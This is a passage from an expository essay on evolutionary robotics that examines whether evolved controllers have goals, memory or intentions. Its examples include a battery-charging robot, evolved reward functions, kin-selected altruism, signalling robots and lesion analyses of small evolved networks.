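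Moving the lamp rules out one rival explanation but leaves others. If a charging point always sits under the lamp, the robot may be seeking the charge, and it will score the same for either target until someone separates them. MacDermott and colleagues prove more generally that if a system can affect a distant outcome only through an intermediate one, it appears at least as goal-directed towards the intermediate outcome as towards the distant one. A robot that approaches lamps only to recharge will therefore look like one whose goal is to reach lamps, unless the link between lamps and charging can be changed.

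The MEG score also depends on how hard the goal is to achieve. In a simulated world of 40 squares, MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target area from one square to several and measured the MEG of the best policy for each size. The score for the stated goal fell as the target grew, because more policies would succeed, making success weaker evidence that the agent was pursuing that goal. When they instead searched for a utility function that fitted the behaviour, the score stayed high, because the agent headed for the nearest target squares and a narrower goal described its behaviour better. Similarly, a robot that avoids walls in a large empty hall gives little evidence that avoiding walls is its goal, because many controllers would avoid them there.

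A controller may score low only because the experimenter measured the wrong things. Any deterministic controller gets the maximum score if its own movements count as the target, since it is perfectly "directed" at doing whatever it does. The measure also requires access to the environment, to find out what other policies would have achieved. Roboticists have that access, but researchers who study wild animals usually don't.

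A high score, even in a well-designed test, is weak evidence of how a controller works. Harvey's two-photocell vehicle would turn towards a clearly visible lamp every time and score the full 0.69 nats. A person on the way to switch the lamp off would get the same score, as would a robot that imagined both turns and compared the results. MacDermott and colleagues expect that reverse-engineering a network could show which variables it steers by, and that the findings could hold up when conditions change. They measure behaviour instead because large neural networks are still so hard to analyse, but a controller of a dozen units is much easier.

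## Experiments comparing what was selected for with what the robots pursue

In 1996 Floreano and Mondada gave the robot from the corridor experiment a battery that ran down and a place to recharge it, but did not include recharging in the fitness function. By generation 240 the best robot was driving to the charger shortly before its battery ran out. Recharging looks like a goal that the experimenters never selected for, but whether it is one depends on how the fitness function worked and on what the robot did when its surroundings changed.

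### The battery-charging robot

The arena measured 40 by 45 cm. A tower of fifteen small lamps, the only light in the room, stood in one corner above a black patch of floor with a radius of about 8 cm. The battery was simulated because a run with the robot's real battery would have taken about six years instead of ten days. A full charge lasted 50 steps, or about 20 seconds. Driving onto the black patch refilled the battery at once, and the workstation ended every trial after at most 150 steps.

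The network had twelve inputs: eight proximity sensors, two light sensors, a floor brightness sensor and a battery level reading. These fed five hidden units, which fed back to one another and drove the two motors. The search adjusted 102 numbers, counting both connection weights and thresholds.

At each step the robot scored V(1 − i), where V and i are again the wheel speed and the strongest proximity reading. Steps on the black patch scored zero. The workstation added up the scores and divided the total by 150, however long the robot had lasted.

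That division rewarded recharging. A robot that never recharges stops after 50 steps, so it can't score more than 50/150, or 0.33, even if it drives perfectly. One that drives equally well and recharges in time can score nearly three times as much. Selection therefore favoured recharging as surely as it favoured avoiding walls, even though no term in the formula refers to the charger. Floreano and Mondada call recharging a sub-goal that the agent created itself, but the experimenters had built a world in which recharging raised the score.

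The best robot of the last generation crossed the arena at nearly full speed, came back with about a tenth of its charge left, turned round on the patch and drove off again. (A later paper by Floreano puts the remaining charge at about 2%, which would be enough for one step.) Floreano and Mondada tested this robot with full and empty batteries and with the lamps off. Floreano's *Evolutionary Re-Adaptation of Neurocontrollers in Changing Environments* adds two tests, one in which the charger stopped working and one in which the lamps moved.

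| Change | What the robot did | Simpler reading that this counts against |
|---|---|---|
| Battery full or nearly empty, same four starting points | Avoided the patch when full, drove straight to it when nearly empty | It crosses the patch by chance, or always heads for light |
| Lamps off | Drove and turned at walls much as before, then circled in mid-arena for its last 18 steps | It finds the patch from a memory of its own movements |
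| Patch in place, but no recharge | Stayed on the patch until the charge ran out | It leaves after a fixed time |
| Lamps in another corner, patch in its old place | Went to the lit corner and stayed near it until the charge ran out | It detects the patch from across the arena |

The last test applies the red-door problem to a real robot. During evolution the light always stood over the charger, so driving to the light and driving to the charger earned the same score. When Floreano separated the light from the charger, the robot went to the light.

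Floreano also continued the evolution for 80 generations with the lamps in each of the other three corners. Robots as good as the original one evolved within about 20 generations. So selection could change the link between light and charger, but it did so through inherited weights, which stayed fixed during each robot's life.

Someone who thinks that the robot wants to recharge, and believes the charger is under the lamps, would correctly predict its behaviour in all four tests. So would someone who knew only a rule: drive and avoid walls, turn towards the light when the charge is low, and stay on black floor until the charge is high. The two descriptions differ over what the robot should do if it finds no charger in the lit corner. A person who wanted to recharge would look elsewhere, but the rule contains no such step. Floreano's robot stayed around the lit corner, but in normal runs it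 reached the charger with only a few steps of charge left, so it probably could not have gone far. A battery that drained more slowly at the end would make a fairer test. On the present evidence, "it wants to recharge" is a convenient summary, but the rule predicts the observed behaviour equally well with fewer assumptions.

### A hidden unit that resembles a map

Floreano and Mondada believe the robot does more than follow such a rule, based on the activity of one of its hidden units, which they label v_h4. While the robot drove, the unit's activity stayed low and steady except just after turns. Once the charge became critical, the activity rose until the robot reached the patch.

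Floreano and Mondada then placed the robot at regularly spaced points and took one reading from each unit at every point, holding the feedback signals at their average values. They repeated this with the robot facing the light and facing away, and with the battery full and low. The readings of v_h4 changed smoothly from place to place. With the robot facing away from the light, the contours lay in regular order around the charging corner. The pattern depended heavily on the direction the robot faced and very little on the battery level. Floreano and Mondada compare v_h4 with the place cells of the rat hippocampus, which fire when the rat is in a particular place, and conclude that the robot had developed an internal representation of its environment.

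The readings don't support that conclusion. Holding the feedback constant removes the network's memory, so each reading depends only on the twelve inputs at that moment. Light intensity varies smoothly across the arena, and almost any unit that adds up light and distance signals will yield a smooth map of it. Information that the sensors already supply doesn't count as an internal representation under the definition used for R. The rise in v_h4 as the charge ran low may also be a response to an input, because the battery sensor measures the charge directly.

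The robot's failures are better evidence of memory. From a few starting positions it missed the patch, usually by a few millimetres and never by more than 3 cm, yet it could reach the patch from those positions if it was already moving. Its recent activity therefore affected where it went. When Floreano and Mondada cut all the feedback connections, the robot could no longer navigate properly, so that experiment can't isolate v_h4's role in homing. Testing that role would require holding v_h4 alone at its low level while the battery ran out and checking whether the robot still reached the patch.

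### Agents with and without motivations

The battery reading seems to switch the robot between two ways of driving. In *Alife Model of Evolutionary Emergence of Purposeful Adaptive Behavior*, Burtsev, Red'ko and Gusarev compared simulated agents with and without such a switch. The agents lived in a row of 900 cells where patches of grass appeared at random. An agent could rest, move, jump, eat or mate, and it died when its energy ran out. There was no fitness function, so an agent left offspring only by surviving and mating.

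Each agent had a network of 63 evolvable weights. In one series of runs two of its inputs were "motivations", which the program calculated from the agent's energy R:

hunger = max((R₀ − R)/R₀, 0)

urge to mate = min(R/R₁, 1)

R₀ is a comfortable level of energy, and R₁ is half of it. At a tenth of R₀, hunger is 0.9 and the urge to mate is 0.2. At R₀, hunger is 0 and the urge to mate is 1. All agents began with reflexes to eat nearby grass and to mate with any neighbour. The motivation inputs started with zero weight, so any use of them had to evolve.

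When grass had a 1 in 2,000 chance of appearing in each cell at each step, both the agents with motivations and those without died out. At 1 in 200, only the agents with motivations survived. At 1 in 20, both survived, and the population with motivations grew larger. The agents without motivations kept trying to mate whenever they saw a neighbour. Those with motivations came to suppress mating when their energy was low, which makes sense because producing a child used energy equal to a tenth of R₀.

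Burtsev and colleagues conclude that purposeful behaviour emerged. But both motivations depend only on R, so the experiment effectively compares agents that can sense their own energy with agents that can't. A third group, with a plain energy reading in place of the motivations, would show whether the formulas contribute anything. The researchers also wrote the formulas by hand, so they defined hunger themselves, and evolution determined only how much it influenced the agents. The published curves are examples rather than averages over repeated runs, so it isn't clear how reliably the middle result recurs.

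### Inherited values

An agent that learns during its life needs a way to tell good outcomes from bad. *Interactions between Learning and Evolution* (Ackley and Littman, 1992) points out that the only unarguable sign of failure in nature is the organism's own death, which comes too late for it to learn from. The paper therefore lets goals evolve along with behaviour.

In their design the genome specifies two small networks that read the same sensors. The action network chooses movements, and learning changes its weights. The evaluation network reduces the sensor readings to a single number E, a judgement of how good the situation is, and its weights stay fixed for life. After each step the agent calculates

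r = E(now) − E(one step earlier)

A positive r makes the agent more likely to repeat its last action in that situation, and a negative r makes it less likely. Offspring inherit the evaluation weights and the starting weights of the action network, but nothing their parents learned.

In this design, an agent's motives are held in a separate evaluation network that researchers can inspect. An agent whose evaluation network scores trees highly will learn to approach trees, whether or not doing so benefits it.

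Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026), in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, rebuilt this world because the original account omitted learning rates, code and statistical tests. The agents live on a 100-by-100 grid with plants to eat, predators, walls, and trees to hide in. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo ran 4,000 trials for each type of agent, ending each trial when the whole population was dead or after 2,000 steps. The results for agents with neural networks were as follows.

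| Agents | Average survival of the population (steps) |
|---|---|
| Learning and evolution | 1,075 |
| Learning only | 1,015 |
| Fixed random weights | 905 |
| Random walk | 864 |
| Evolution only | 837 |

The combination of evolution and learning did best, in line with the original claim. But the agents that only learned came within about 60 steps of it, although they inherited nothing shaped by selection. Evolved values can therefore explain only a small part of the advantage in these runs. Evolution without learning did worse than no evolution at all, perhaps because 2,000 steps leave room for few generations. Replacing the networks with short lists of if-then rules added about 200 steps, more than three times what evolution added to learning.

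### Networks that teach themselves

An evaluation network scores an action after the agent has taken it. In the 1990s Stefano Nolfi and Domenico Parisi instead tried a network with two groups of output units, both fed by the same sensors. One group drives the motors. The other produces target values for the first, and learning moves the motor outputs towards those targets. *Learning and evolution*, a review of research on the two processes, describes the general idea that an agent's senses carry a great deal of information that bears only very indirectly on how well it is doing, and that evolution may be able to turn this information into teaching signals.

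The targets a robot inherits need not match the best actions. Suppose that the best motor output in some situation is 0.8, that a newborn robot starts at 0.2, and that each update moves the output a tenth of the remaining way to the target. (These figures are invented.) After thirteen updates, a target of 0.8 gives an output of only 0.65, while a target of 1.0 gives 0.80. If robots live for about thirteen updates and are scored on their performance at the end, selection will favour the target of 1.0. A robot with that target that lived longer would overshoot, reaching 0.97 after thirty updates. Even someone who could read the targets directly would therefore need to know how long the robots had lived to infer what behaviour the targets were selected to produce.

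### Why the best reward differs from fitness

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, asked which reward function a learning agent should have if its designer cares only about its fitness. They tested every reward function on a coarse grid, rather than evolving one, and kept the one whose agents achieved the highest average fitness. Their result therefore shows what selection would favour if it searched thoroughly.

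One of Singh and colleagues' worlds is a six-by-six grid, divided by walls into four rooms. Food is always available in one corner and water in another, and the corners change from one agent's lifetime to the next. The agent gains one unit of fitness for each step on which it isn't hungry, and a meal satisfies it for a single step. Drinking earns no fitness, but a thirsty agent can't eat, and an agent that has drunk becomes thirsty again with probability 0.1 at each step. The experiment compared 3,240 reward functions, which could depend only on hunger and thirst, over lifetimes of 75,000 steps.

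| State | Fitness per step | Best reward found |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry, thirsty | 1 | 1.0 |
| Neither | 1 | 0.5 |

The best agents were penalized for thirst itself. When hungry, they received 0.04 less reward if they were also thirsty. Every reward function that beat the best fitness-based one also penalized thirst.

The reason is the agent's learning method, Q-learning, which keeps an estimate of the long-run value of each action in each situation. After every action, it moves that action's estimate part of the way towards the reward received plus 0.99 times the highest estimate for the next situation. Suppose that the estimate moves a tenth of the way each time, that each action gets credit for the state it leads to, and that a successful trip consists of a drink, five moves and a meal. If only meals bring a reward,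 the first trip raises only the value of eating. The second trip also raises the value of the last move before the meal, and the drink first gets credit on the seventh. That credit is 0.1⁷ × 0.99⁶, less than a ten-millionth, which is negligible compared with the agent's random starting estimates of up to 0.001 in either direction. The credit grows with further trips, but the agent loses meals in the meantime.

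With the thirst penalty, the first drink improves the reward by 0.04, and a tenth of that is 0.004, well above the initial noise.

The penalty for thirst can also be too large. A drink keeps thirst away for ten steps on average, so with a penalty of 0.04 per step, it prevents a loss of about 0.4, slightly less than the reward for a meal without thirst. With a penalty of 0.4 per step, a drink is worth about eight meals. Singh and colleagues found that agents with such large penalties avoided thirst far more often than the best agents but ate too little.

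A perfect planner would not need a thirst penalty, because it would work out that drinking leads to eating. Sorg, Singh and Lewis argue more generally in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* that rewards that depart from the designer's goal can help an agent whose abilities are limited. If so, we should expect evolved learners, which are all limited, to value things other than fitness even when selection has worked well.

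In a second world, what the agents pursue can differ greatly from what they were selected for. Food sits in closed boxes and escapes soon after a box opens. In one condition, no food appears for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. The best of about 54,000 reward functions made opening boxes rewarding in itself, so the agents spent the first half of their lives opening empty boxes. An observer who saw only that half would conclude that their goal had nothing to do with survival. But these agents started eating efficiently as soon as food appeared, whereas agents with fitness-based rewards still had to learn.

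### When inherited values drift

The thirst penalty differs from fitness because the difference helps. Inherited values can also go wrong when selection stops correcting them. According to Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo, Ackley and Littman reported such a case, which they called shielding, from runs of more than three million steps. If agents inherit good enough behaviour, their evaluation networks can deteriorate with little harm to the agents.

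The learning rule in the new version suggests how this could happen. When an agent chooses between two actions, each update changes its preference for the action it took in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability it already gave that action. Suppose a mutation makes the agent dislike eating plants. A newborn that eats plants half the time will quickly unlearn the habit and starve. One that eats them 99% of the time learns fifty times more slowly from each meal, and may die of something else before it unlearns the habit. Its offspring inherit the dislike and also eat plants.

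Anyone watching these agents would say that they like plants, and would discover the mistake only if the plants changed so that the inherited habit no longer applied. The agents would then have to learn what to eat, and because of their values they would learn the wrong thing. The runs by Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo were far too short to test for shielding, so the original report remains the only evidence for it.

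Other simulations fit the same pattern of values becoming unreliable where little depends on them. *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action*, which simulates birth and death rather than using a fitness score, found in 2024 that rewards for less important foods were less stable than those for normal food, and that too much food stopped the rewards from evolving. A similar cause may explain why the best reward function in the hungry-thirsty world, oddly, gives twice as much reward for being fed and thirsty as for being fed and not thirsty. Singh and colleagues ignore these two states in their analysis because agents are so rarely in them. Rewards for such rare states have little effect on fitness.

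An agent that learns from reward may also learn not to reproduce, because learning can change its preference for any action, including mating (Griffioen, Smit and Eiben, 2008). Selection would work against this as long as the reward system is inherited. *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation* (Batali and Grundy, 1996) argues that motivation has to evolve together with the behaviour it evaluates. Shielding is an example of what can happen when good behaviour evolves ahead of the motivation.

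### Altruism and relatedness

In the experiments described so far, each agent's score depended mainly on its own behaviour. When robots affect one another's scores, selection can produce behaviour that people describe in moral terms, such as altruism or deceit.

In an experiment that Floreano and Keller review, groups of ten small robots pushed tokens towards a white wall. One robot could move a small token and earned one unit for it. A large token needed at least two robots and earned one unit for every member of the group. When only large tokens were present, robots evolved to cooperate in pushing them in all 20 runs, so their networks, which had fewer than 15 units, were capable of the coordination. When both sizes were present, groups of unrelated robots specialised in small tokens, while groups of clones mostly pushed large ones, even though this put the individuals doing the pushing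 at a disadvantage.

Biologists explain this difference with Hamilton's rule, which predicts that selection favours a costly helping act if

r × b > c

where c is the cost to the helper, b is the benefit to others and r is their genetic relatedness to the helper, measured against the population as a whole. Suppose that a robot could push two small tokens in the time it takes to help with a large one. It gives up two units and gains one, so c is 1. If the large token wouldn't move without it, the other nine robots gain one unit each, so b is 9. Helping pays if r is greater than 1/9. Clones, with r = 1, are far above that threshold, and unrelated robots, with r = 0, are below it.

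Experiments with clones and strangers test only the extremes of relatedness. In 2011, Waibel, Floreano and Keller varied the costs and benefits of helping among simulated foraging robots and found that Hamilton's rule correctly predicted how closely related the robots had to be for altruism to evolve.

The rule describes which controllers spread, so it doesn't show that the robots care about their relatives. The token-pushing robots could sense nearby objects and the colours of the walls, but they could not recognise kin. A robot from a clonal group would presumably keep pushing large tokens if it were placed among unrelated robots, because its controller steers towards tokens and has no information about who benefits.

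### Whether deception needs an intention

Robots that could signal with lights followed the same pattern. A robot that lit up near food helped others find it and then had to compete with them. Floreano and Keller report that related robots readily evolved this signalling despite the competition, but that unrelated robots never did when selection acted on individuals. Among the experiments behind their review, Floreano, Mitri, Magnenat and Keller found in 2007 that unrelated robots could evolve to mislead one another with their lights. Mitri, Floreano and Keller found in 2009 that robots competing for food evolved to give off less light near it, which withheld information from their rivals.

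Some of these robots deceived others, in the sense that their signals led other robots to act against their own interests and to the senders' benefit. In everyday use, "deception" also implies that the sender intends to mislead. Showing that a controller has this goal requires a separate test.

Selection would favour a simple reflex to dim the light near food just as strongly as a scheme to outwit rivals, so the dimming itself is not evidence of a scheme. An experimenter could distinguish the two by reversing the receivers' response, so that light near food drove rivals away. A robot that dimmed its light to keep the food to itself should then switch the light on, while a robot with only the reflex would go on dimming it, and only later generations would change.

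Another experiment in Floreano and Keller's review produced concealment that is hard to call intentional. Predator robots evolved against prey that could drive twice as fast but could detect them only at very close range. Some predators began backing against a wall and waiting. Their bodies reflected less infrared light than the white walls did, so fast-moving prey noticed them too late. The predators had only a camera and distance sensors, which could not measure how visible they were to the prey. They could not have adjusted their position to stay hidden, so staying hidden was not their goal by the definition used here, even though people would call the behavior an ambush. Human deceivers usually can adjust, for example by changing their story when they notice that a victim is becoming suspicious.

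### Goals in larger systems

In all these experiments, the designers supplied the signals on which any motives the agents might have were based. The charging robot had a battery sensor, Burtsev's agents had a hunger signal, and the rewards that Singh and colleagues compared could depend only on hunger, thirst, and the state of the boxes. The search set how much each signal counted. A larger system that forms its own categories could acquire goals about things nobody gave it an input for, and researchers can't tell from these experiments what those goals would be.

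Learning can further separate what an agent pursues from what was selected for. *Reward Function Design*, a forum post about AI systems that learn from reward, notes that these systems generally judge complex plans by a learned estimate of value rather than by the reward, and that the two differ in unfamiliar situations. The same could happen in the hungry-thirsty world. An agent that has learned which corner holds the water would at first return to that corner if someone moved the water. Fitness, inherited reward and learned value can then all favour different actions.

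In a grid of 36 squares, researchers can print out all three and compare them. They can also move a lamp or a water source and see which of them the agent follows. With a large network, they would first have to work out which outcomes to separate, and a network with a goal they hadn't thought of could pass every test they ran.

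## What dissection of evolved networks shows about how they decide

Moving a lamp or a water source shows what a robot steers towards, but not how its network selects a movement. To learn that, researchers have to examine the network itself. If it has only a few dozen units, they can sometimes write out the complete rules that turn one state into the next.

### Taking a controller apart

Neurologists have to learn from whatever damage their patients have. Cliff and Noble (1997), in *Knowledge-Based Vision and Simple Visual Machines*, recount a study by Warrington and Taylor of people with damage to the parietal areas of the brain. Patients with damage on the left could perceive an object's shape but could say little about its name or purpose. Patients with damage on the right could describe an object in an ordinary view but failed to recognise one from an unusual angle, such as a clarinet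 seen end-on.

Researchers can choose which part of an evolved network to damage. In a Markov Brain, the evolved network of logic gates, they can lesion a single node by forcing it to 0 for a full set of trials and then to 1 for another. If the score stays the same both times, the node can be ignored. To disable a sensor, they can shuffle its readings, which keeps the signals at their usual size but removes the useful information. Lesion results are easy to over-interpret, though. Cutting all the feedback in the battery-charging robot stopped it from navigating at all, which showed that the feedback mattered but not what it was for.

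To find out what the parts do together, researchers treat the network, body and surroundings as one system and look for its attractors, the states or repeating cycles of states that it settles into from many starting points. Cliff and Noble describe a simulated robot with only two light sensors that evolved to drive to the middle of a round room. The analysis found attractors that matched situations such as being at the centre, but no stored version of the view from there and no step that compared such a view with the current one. The robot's movement changed what it saw, which changed the state of the network, and this loop brought the robot to the middle and kept it there. Researchers at Sussex were publishing analyses of this kind by 1992, including one of two evolved networks in *Analysis of Evolved Sensory-Motor Controllers* (Cliff, Husbands and Harvey, 1992).

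Information measures such as R help when a network is too complex to trace by hand. Researchers calculate them from recordings of the network and its world over many trials. These measures detect only correlations, so they work best alongside lesions or tracing.

### A triangle, a rectangle and two patches of light

Harvey, Husbands and Cliff (1994), in *Seeing the Light*, evolved a robot that could tell two shapes apart. It hung from an overhead frame, and motors moved it as if it had a left and a right wheel. Its camera produced an image of 64 by 64 pixels, but the network received only the average brightness of three circular patches of that image, each as a whole number from 0 to 15. The genome specified the size and position of the patches.

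A white paper rectangle and a white paper triangle, both 21 cm wide and 29.5 cm high, hung on one dark wall. The fitness function rewarded the robot for getting close to the triangle and penalised it for getting close to the rectangle. Harvey and colleagues started with 30 controllers from a population that had already evolved to approach a small white target. After about 15 generations, some controllers reached the triangle from all four starting positions.

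The best controller used only two of its three patches. It had one motor unit to drive the left wheel forward, another to drive it backward and a third to drive the right wheel forward.

| Patch 1 | Patch 2 | What happens in the network | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark | Dark | A loop of four other units takes over | Turns |
| Bright | Dark | The right wheel's unit is active | Turns |
| Fairly bright | Fairly bright | The left wheel's two units cancel out, and the right wheel's unit is active | Turns |
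| Bright | Bright | Inhibition leaves only the right wheel's unit active | Turns |
| Dark | Bright | Both forward units are active, and the backward unit is blocked | Goes straight |

The robot therefore turns until patch 2 falls on something white while patch 1 stays dark, which happens at the edge of a shape. Then it drives forward. If the edge belongs to the rectangle, the white area grows until it fills both patches, and the robot turns away towards the triangle. If the edge belongs to the triangle, patch 1 also brightens as the robot gets closer, but a slight turn darkens it again while patch 2 stays bright, so the robot wobbles and keeps driving forward.

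Husbands and colleagues summarise this as fixating on the triangle's sloping edge. They also say that the robot goes straight whenever the two inputs differ, and call their summary crude. It is crude because the robot turns when the inputs differ in one of the two directions, as the unit-by-unit account shows.

No part of the network counts corners or sides. The robot still preferred the triangle when the experimenters changed the targets' relative positions, but I would expect it to approach a leaning rectangle too if the slope were right. *Seeing the Light* reports no such test.

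People seem to handle shapes differently, at least in some tasks. Cliff and Noble describe experiments in which Shepard and Metzler showed people pairs of line drawings and asked whether both depicted the same solid object. When they did, the time people took to answer increased linearly with the angle between the two views. This suggests that people rotate an internal model of the object until it matches, although that interpretation is disputed. The Sussex robot has no internal model that it could rotate.

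Dissection of a related controller, which followed a single white target, showed that it used an accidental source of noise. A software error had disabled the touch sensors, and one touch input was producing random values between 0 and 0.25. The evolved network fed this noise into two feedback loops that made the robot turn when it saw nothing bright, so repairing the fault would have removed a working part of the controller.

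Both controllers relied on the position of the patches for some of the processing that one might expect the network to do. The more recent *What if Eye...?* (2025) also evolves the eye and the network together, to study how the demands of an environment shape each.

### Telling a cylinder from a wall by moving

The Sussex robot had to point its patches at an edge before it could respond correctly. A robot that Nolfi describes in *Evolving Emergent Behaviours* depends on movement even more. This robot, a Khepera like the corridor robot, has to find the one cylinder in a walled arena and stay close to it. Its infrared sensor readings near a wall overlap heavily with those near the cylinder.

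That overlap would limit the accuracy of any network trained to classify single readings. Suppose, for illustration, that the two objects are equally common, that 60% of readings come from patterns only one of them produces, and that the other 40% fit both equally well. The best possible classifier gets the 60% right and guesses correctly on half of the rest, so it is correct 80% of the time. Extra units or longer training can't improve on this, because the ambiguous readings don't contain the information needed to tell the objects apart.

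A moving robot gets more readings, and its own actions determine which ones. Evolution found a solution that never classifies the object at all. A network with direct connections from sensors to motors is enough, and it amounts to four rules:

- drive forward when no sensor is active
- turn left when the sensors on the right are active
- turn right when the sensors on the left are active
- back up when the front sensors are active

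The robot follows the same rules near both objects. Near a wall, they carry it away. In front of the cylinder, driving forward changes the sensor readings so that the robot backs up, and backing up changes them so that it drives forward again. The robot therefore stays beside the cylinder, rocking back and forth or from side to side. Nolfi calls this a behavioural attractor and found it in every replication of the experiment. To check this, he started a robot at random positions, let it run for 500 cycles and plotted its movements whenever it was within 45 mm of either object.

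The robot's network has no state that means "cylinder", and there is no moment at which it decides, though someone watching would say that the robot had recognised the cylinder. The outcome depends on the object's shape and on exact quantities, such as how sharply the robot turns for a given sensor reading. A much wider cylinder has a flatter surface, so at some width the robot would probably respond to it as it does to a wall, a mistake that a person who had understood the task wouldn't make.

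### When the circle-catching agent commits itself

Evolved agents with internal state can reach something more like a decision. Beer closely studied one that catches falling circles and avoids falling diamonds. It was the best agent from fourteen evolutionary runs, only seven of which produced agents that scored above 90%.

The agent first moves sideways until the object is centred in its view, then scans back and forth across it. The first half of this movement is much the same for circles and diamonds, and the paths clearly separate at the agent's second change of direction. After that, its scans of a circle get narrower until the circle is centred, but it moves far to the side if the object is a diamond. Beer also showed it shapes that were part circle and part diamond, and reports that it sorted them categorically, much as people hear a sound halfway between two consonants as one or the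 other.

The network could have settled on a course before the visible split, or could still have been able to reverse it afterwards, so we can't tell from the split when the agent became committed. Beer's approach focuses on which later behaviour an internal state makes possible and how sensitive that state is to further input. On that view, an agent is committed once no input it is still likely to receive would change the outcome.

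A single unit of the kind described earlier, with feedback onto itself, shows how this can work. With a feedback weight of 8, a bias of −4 and no input, its state settles near 0.2 if it starts below 4 and near 7.8 if it starts above 4. Suppose that the low state leads to catching and the high state to avoiding, and that the unit starts low. A steady input of 1 never moves the state past 4, but an input of 2 does if it lasts long enough. If that input stops when the state is at 3.9, the unit falls back to the low state, but if it stops at 4.1, the unit continues to the high state without further input. An opposing input of more than about 1.07 could still bring it back, so the choice can be reversed later.

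In Beer's agent, the position of the body is also part of the system. The agent's eye covers 30 degrees, so a diamond 30 units above the eye drops out of view if the agent is more than about 29 units to one side. The diamond takes another 10 time units to land. The agent could travel up to 50 units in that time and so could still reverse its choice, but no new sensory input would prompt it to do so.

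### How much of the world a network stores

Marstaller, Hintze and Adami made the falling-object task harder by requiring memory. In *The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks*, an agent on a 20-by-20 grid has to catch blocks two cells wide and avoid blocks four cells wide. The blocks fall diagonally, and the agent's four sensors have a blind gap in the middle. Only three of the eight possible sensor patterns identify the size of the block. To succeed, the agent has to compare readings from at least two moments.

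The researchers used their measure R to find out how much these agents stored. For a worked example, it is easiest to write R as

R = H(E | S) − H(E | S, M)

where H is uncertainty in bits. The first term is how uncertain the world E remains to someone who knows the sensor readings S, and the second is how uncertain it remains to someone who also knows the internal states M.

Suppose a block is small or large and moves left or right, with all four combinations equally likely, so describing it takes two bits. The sensors currently show only its size, which leaves one bit of uncertainty about its direction. Suppose also that the network has one bit of memory.

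| What the memory bit stores | Uncertainty left once sensors and memory are known | R |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 1 bit | 0 |
| Direction | 0 | 1 bit |
| Direction, but wrong a quarter of the time | 0.81 bits | 0.19 bits |
| 1 for "large, moving right" or "small, moving left", otherwise 0 | 0 | 1 bit |

In the first row, the memory is accurate but only repeats what the sensors already show. In the last row, the memory bit alone is unrelated to direction, but together with the size it gives the direction exactly. Inspecting units one by one can therefore miss this information.

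Marstaller and colleagues ran evolution 200 times with Markov Brains and 200 times with neural networks whose layout could evolve. Each network had 16 nodes, and each run lasted 10,000 generations. On average, R rose along with the score over the generations, and R rose further in the Markov Brains. Eighteen of the 200 Markov Brain runs reached a perfect score on the 80 test trials, while the best neural network got 77 right.

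It is less clear that storing more information made the agents better. Final Markov Brains with higher R tended to score higher (rank correlation 0.55), but there was no significant relationship among the neural networks. In an earlier experiment with fixed layouts, R stayed roughly constant while the scores improved.

The agents' internal states shared more information with the state of the world two steps earlier than with its state one step earlier, three steps earlier or at present. This is more consistent with the demands of the task than with a general tendency to accumulate information, since an agent needs at least two steps to see which way a block is moving and has to act soon afterwards. In the Markov Brains, the link between current sensor readings and the next action also weakened after an initial rise, as one would expect if the agents relied increasingly on stored information.

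One of the perfect Markov Brains reduces to eight logical rules, and part of it can be interpreted. Node 6 will be on at the next step if node 4 is off now and either sensor 0 or node 6 is on. So when sensor 0, at one end of the eye, detects a block, node 6 switches on and stays on until node 4 turns it off. If sensor 2, on the far side of the blind gap, detects the block while node 6 is still on, node 10 switches on at the next step. This sequence shows that the block has crossed the eye, which a single reading could not show.

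The remaining rules are harder to follow. Four other combinations of signals can switch on node 10. While sensor 2 is inactive, node 6 can stay on only if node 5 is on too, and node 5 depends on sensor 2 and nodes 10, 12 and 14. Marstaller and colleagues call such designs "epistemically opaque", meaning that we can have the exact rules and still not understand how they solve the task. A shorter set of rules might help, but finding the shortest is probably computationally intractable.

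The readable part of the network allows a direct test of what the memory does. An experimenter could switch node 6 on during a trial in which sensor 0 had detected nothing. If the agent then behaved as though the block had come from sensor 0's side, the stored bit would be guiding its choice, not just correlating with it.

### A robot that has to remember where it has been

The falling-block agents need to remember for only a couple of steps. In *Neuroevolution of a Recurrent Neural Network for Spatial and Working Memory*, Zou, Scott and colleagues (2021) gave a simulated robot a task that psychologists use with rats. A maze with a series of T-junctions leads to four rewards. Each reward counts only once, so the robot has to visit all four without repeats. Doors close behind it so it can't turn back, and it returns to the start between visits. The network has 91 inputs, 50 recurrent units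 and 7,150 evolved weights.

Zou and colleagues took the best robot from each of five runs and shuffled either one kind of sensor reading or one group of weights at every step. The maximum score was 5.

| What they shuffled | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.65 |
| Accelerometer | 3.49 |
| Proximity sensors | 3.29 |
| Camera | 3.21 |
| Recurrent weights | 2.95 |
| Input weights | 2.93 |
| Output weights | 2.84 |

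No single kind of sensor made a statistically significant difference, but each group of weights did. Zou and colleagues conclude that the dynamics of the recurrent network were key to performance.

But a network can be essential for driving even if it has no memory. With its weights scrambled, the robot kept most of its score, presumably because the doors and a hand-written obstacle-avoidance routine guided it through the maze. A rough calculation also suggests that the undamaged score is weak evidence of memory. During evolution, the best robots needed just under 3,500 steps to collect all four rewards. The robots in the lesion tests averaged 4,644 steps, enough for about five visits. A robot that chose a path at random on each visit would, on average, find 3.05 different rewards in five visits and make 1.95 repeats. The fitness function subtracts 0.2 for each repeat and adds up to 1 for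 returning home, so the random robot could average as much as 3.66.

Zou and colleagues also tried to read the robot's memory from its 50 recurrent units. They averaged the units' activity at each place over 15 trials and matched the activity in five new trials to the closest average. This method identified the robot's exact location in 58% of places. Before the first junction, it predicted which of the four paths the robot would take 41% of the time, against 25% by chance. Before the second junction, it predicted the turn 77% of the time on one side of the maze and 69% on the other, against 50% by chance. But on the way back, it failed to identify which of two paths the robot had just taken, with success rates of 47% and 55%, no better than guessing.

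The location result may reflect what the robot could see, since the maze had landmarks on its walls. A robot already drifting left before a junction would also get slightly different sensor readings than one drifting right. So neither result necessarily shows stored information in the sense of R.

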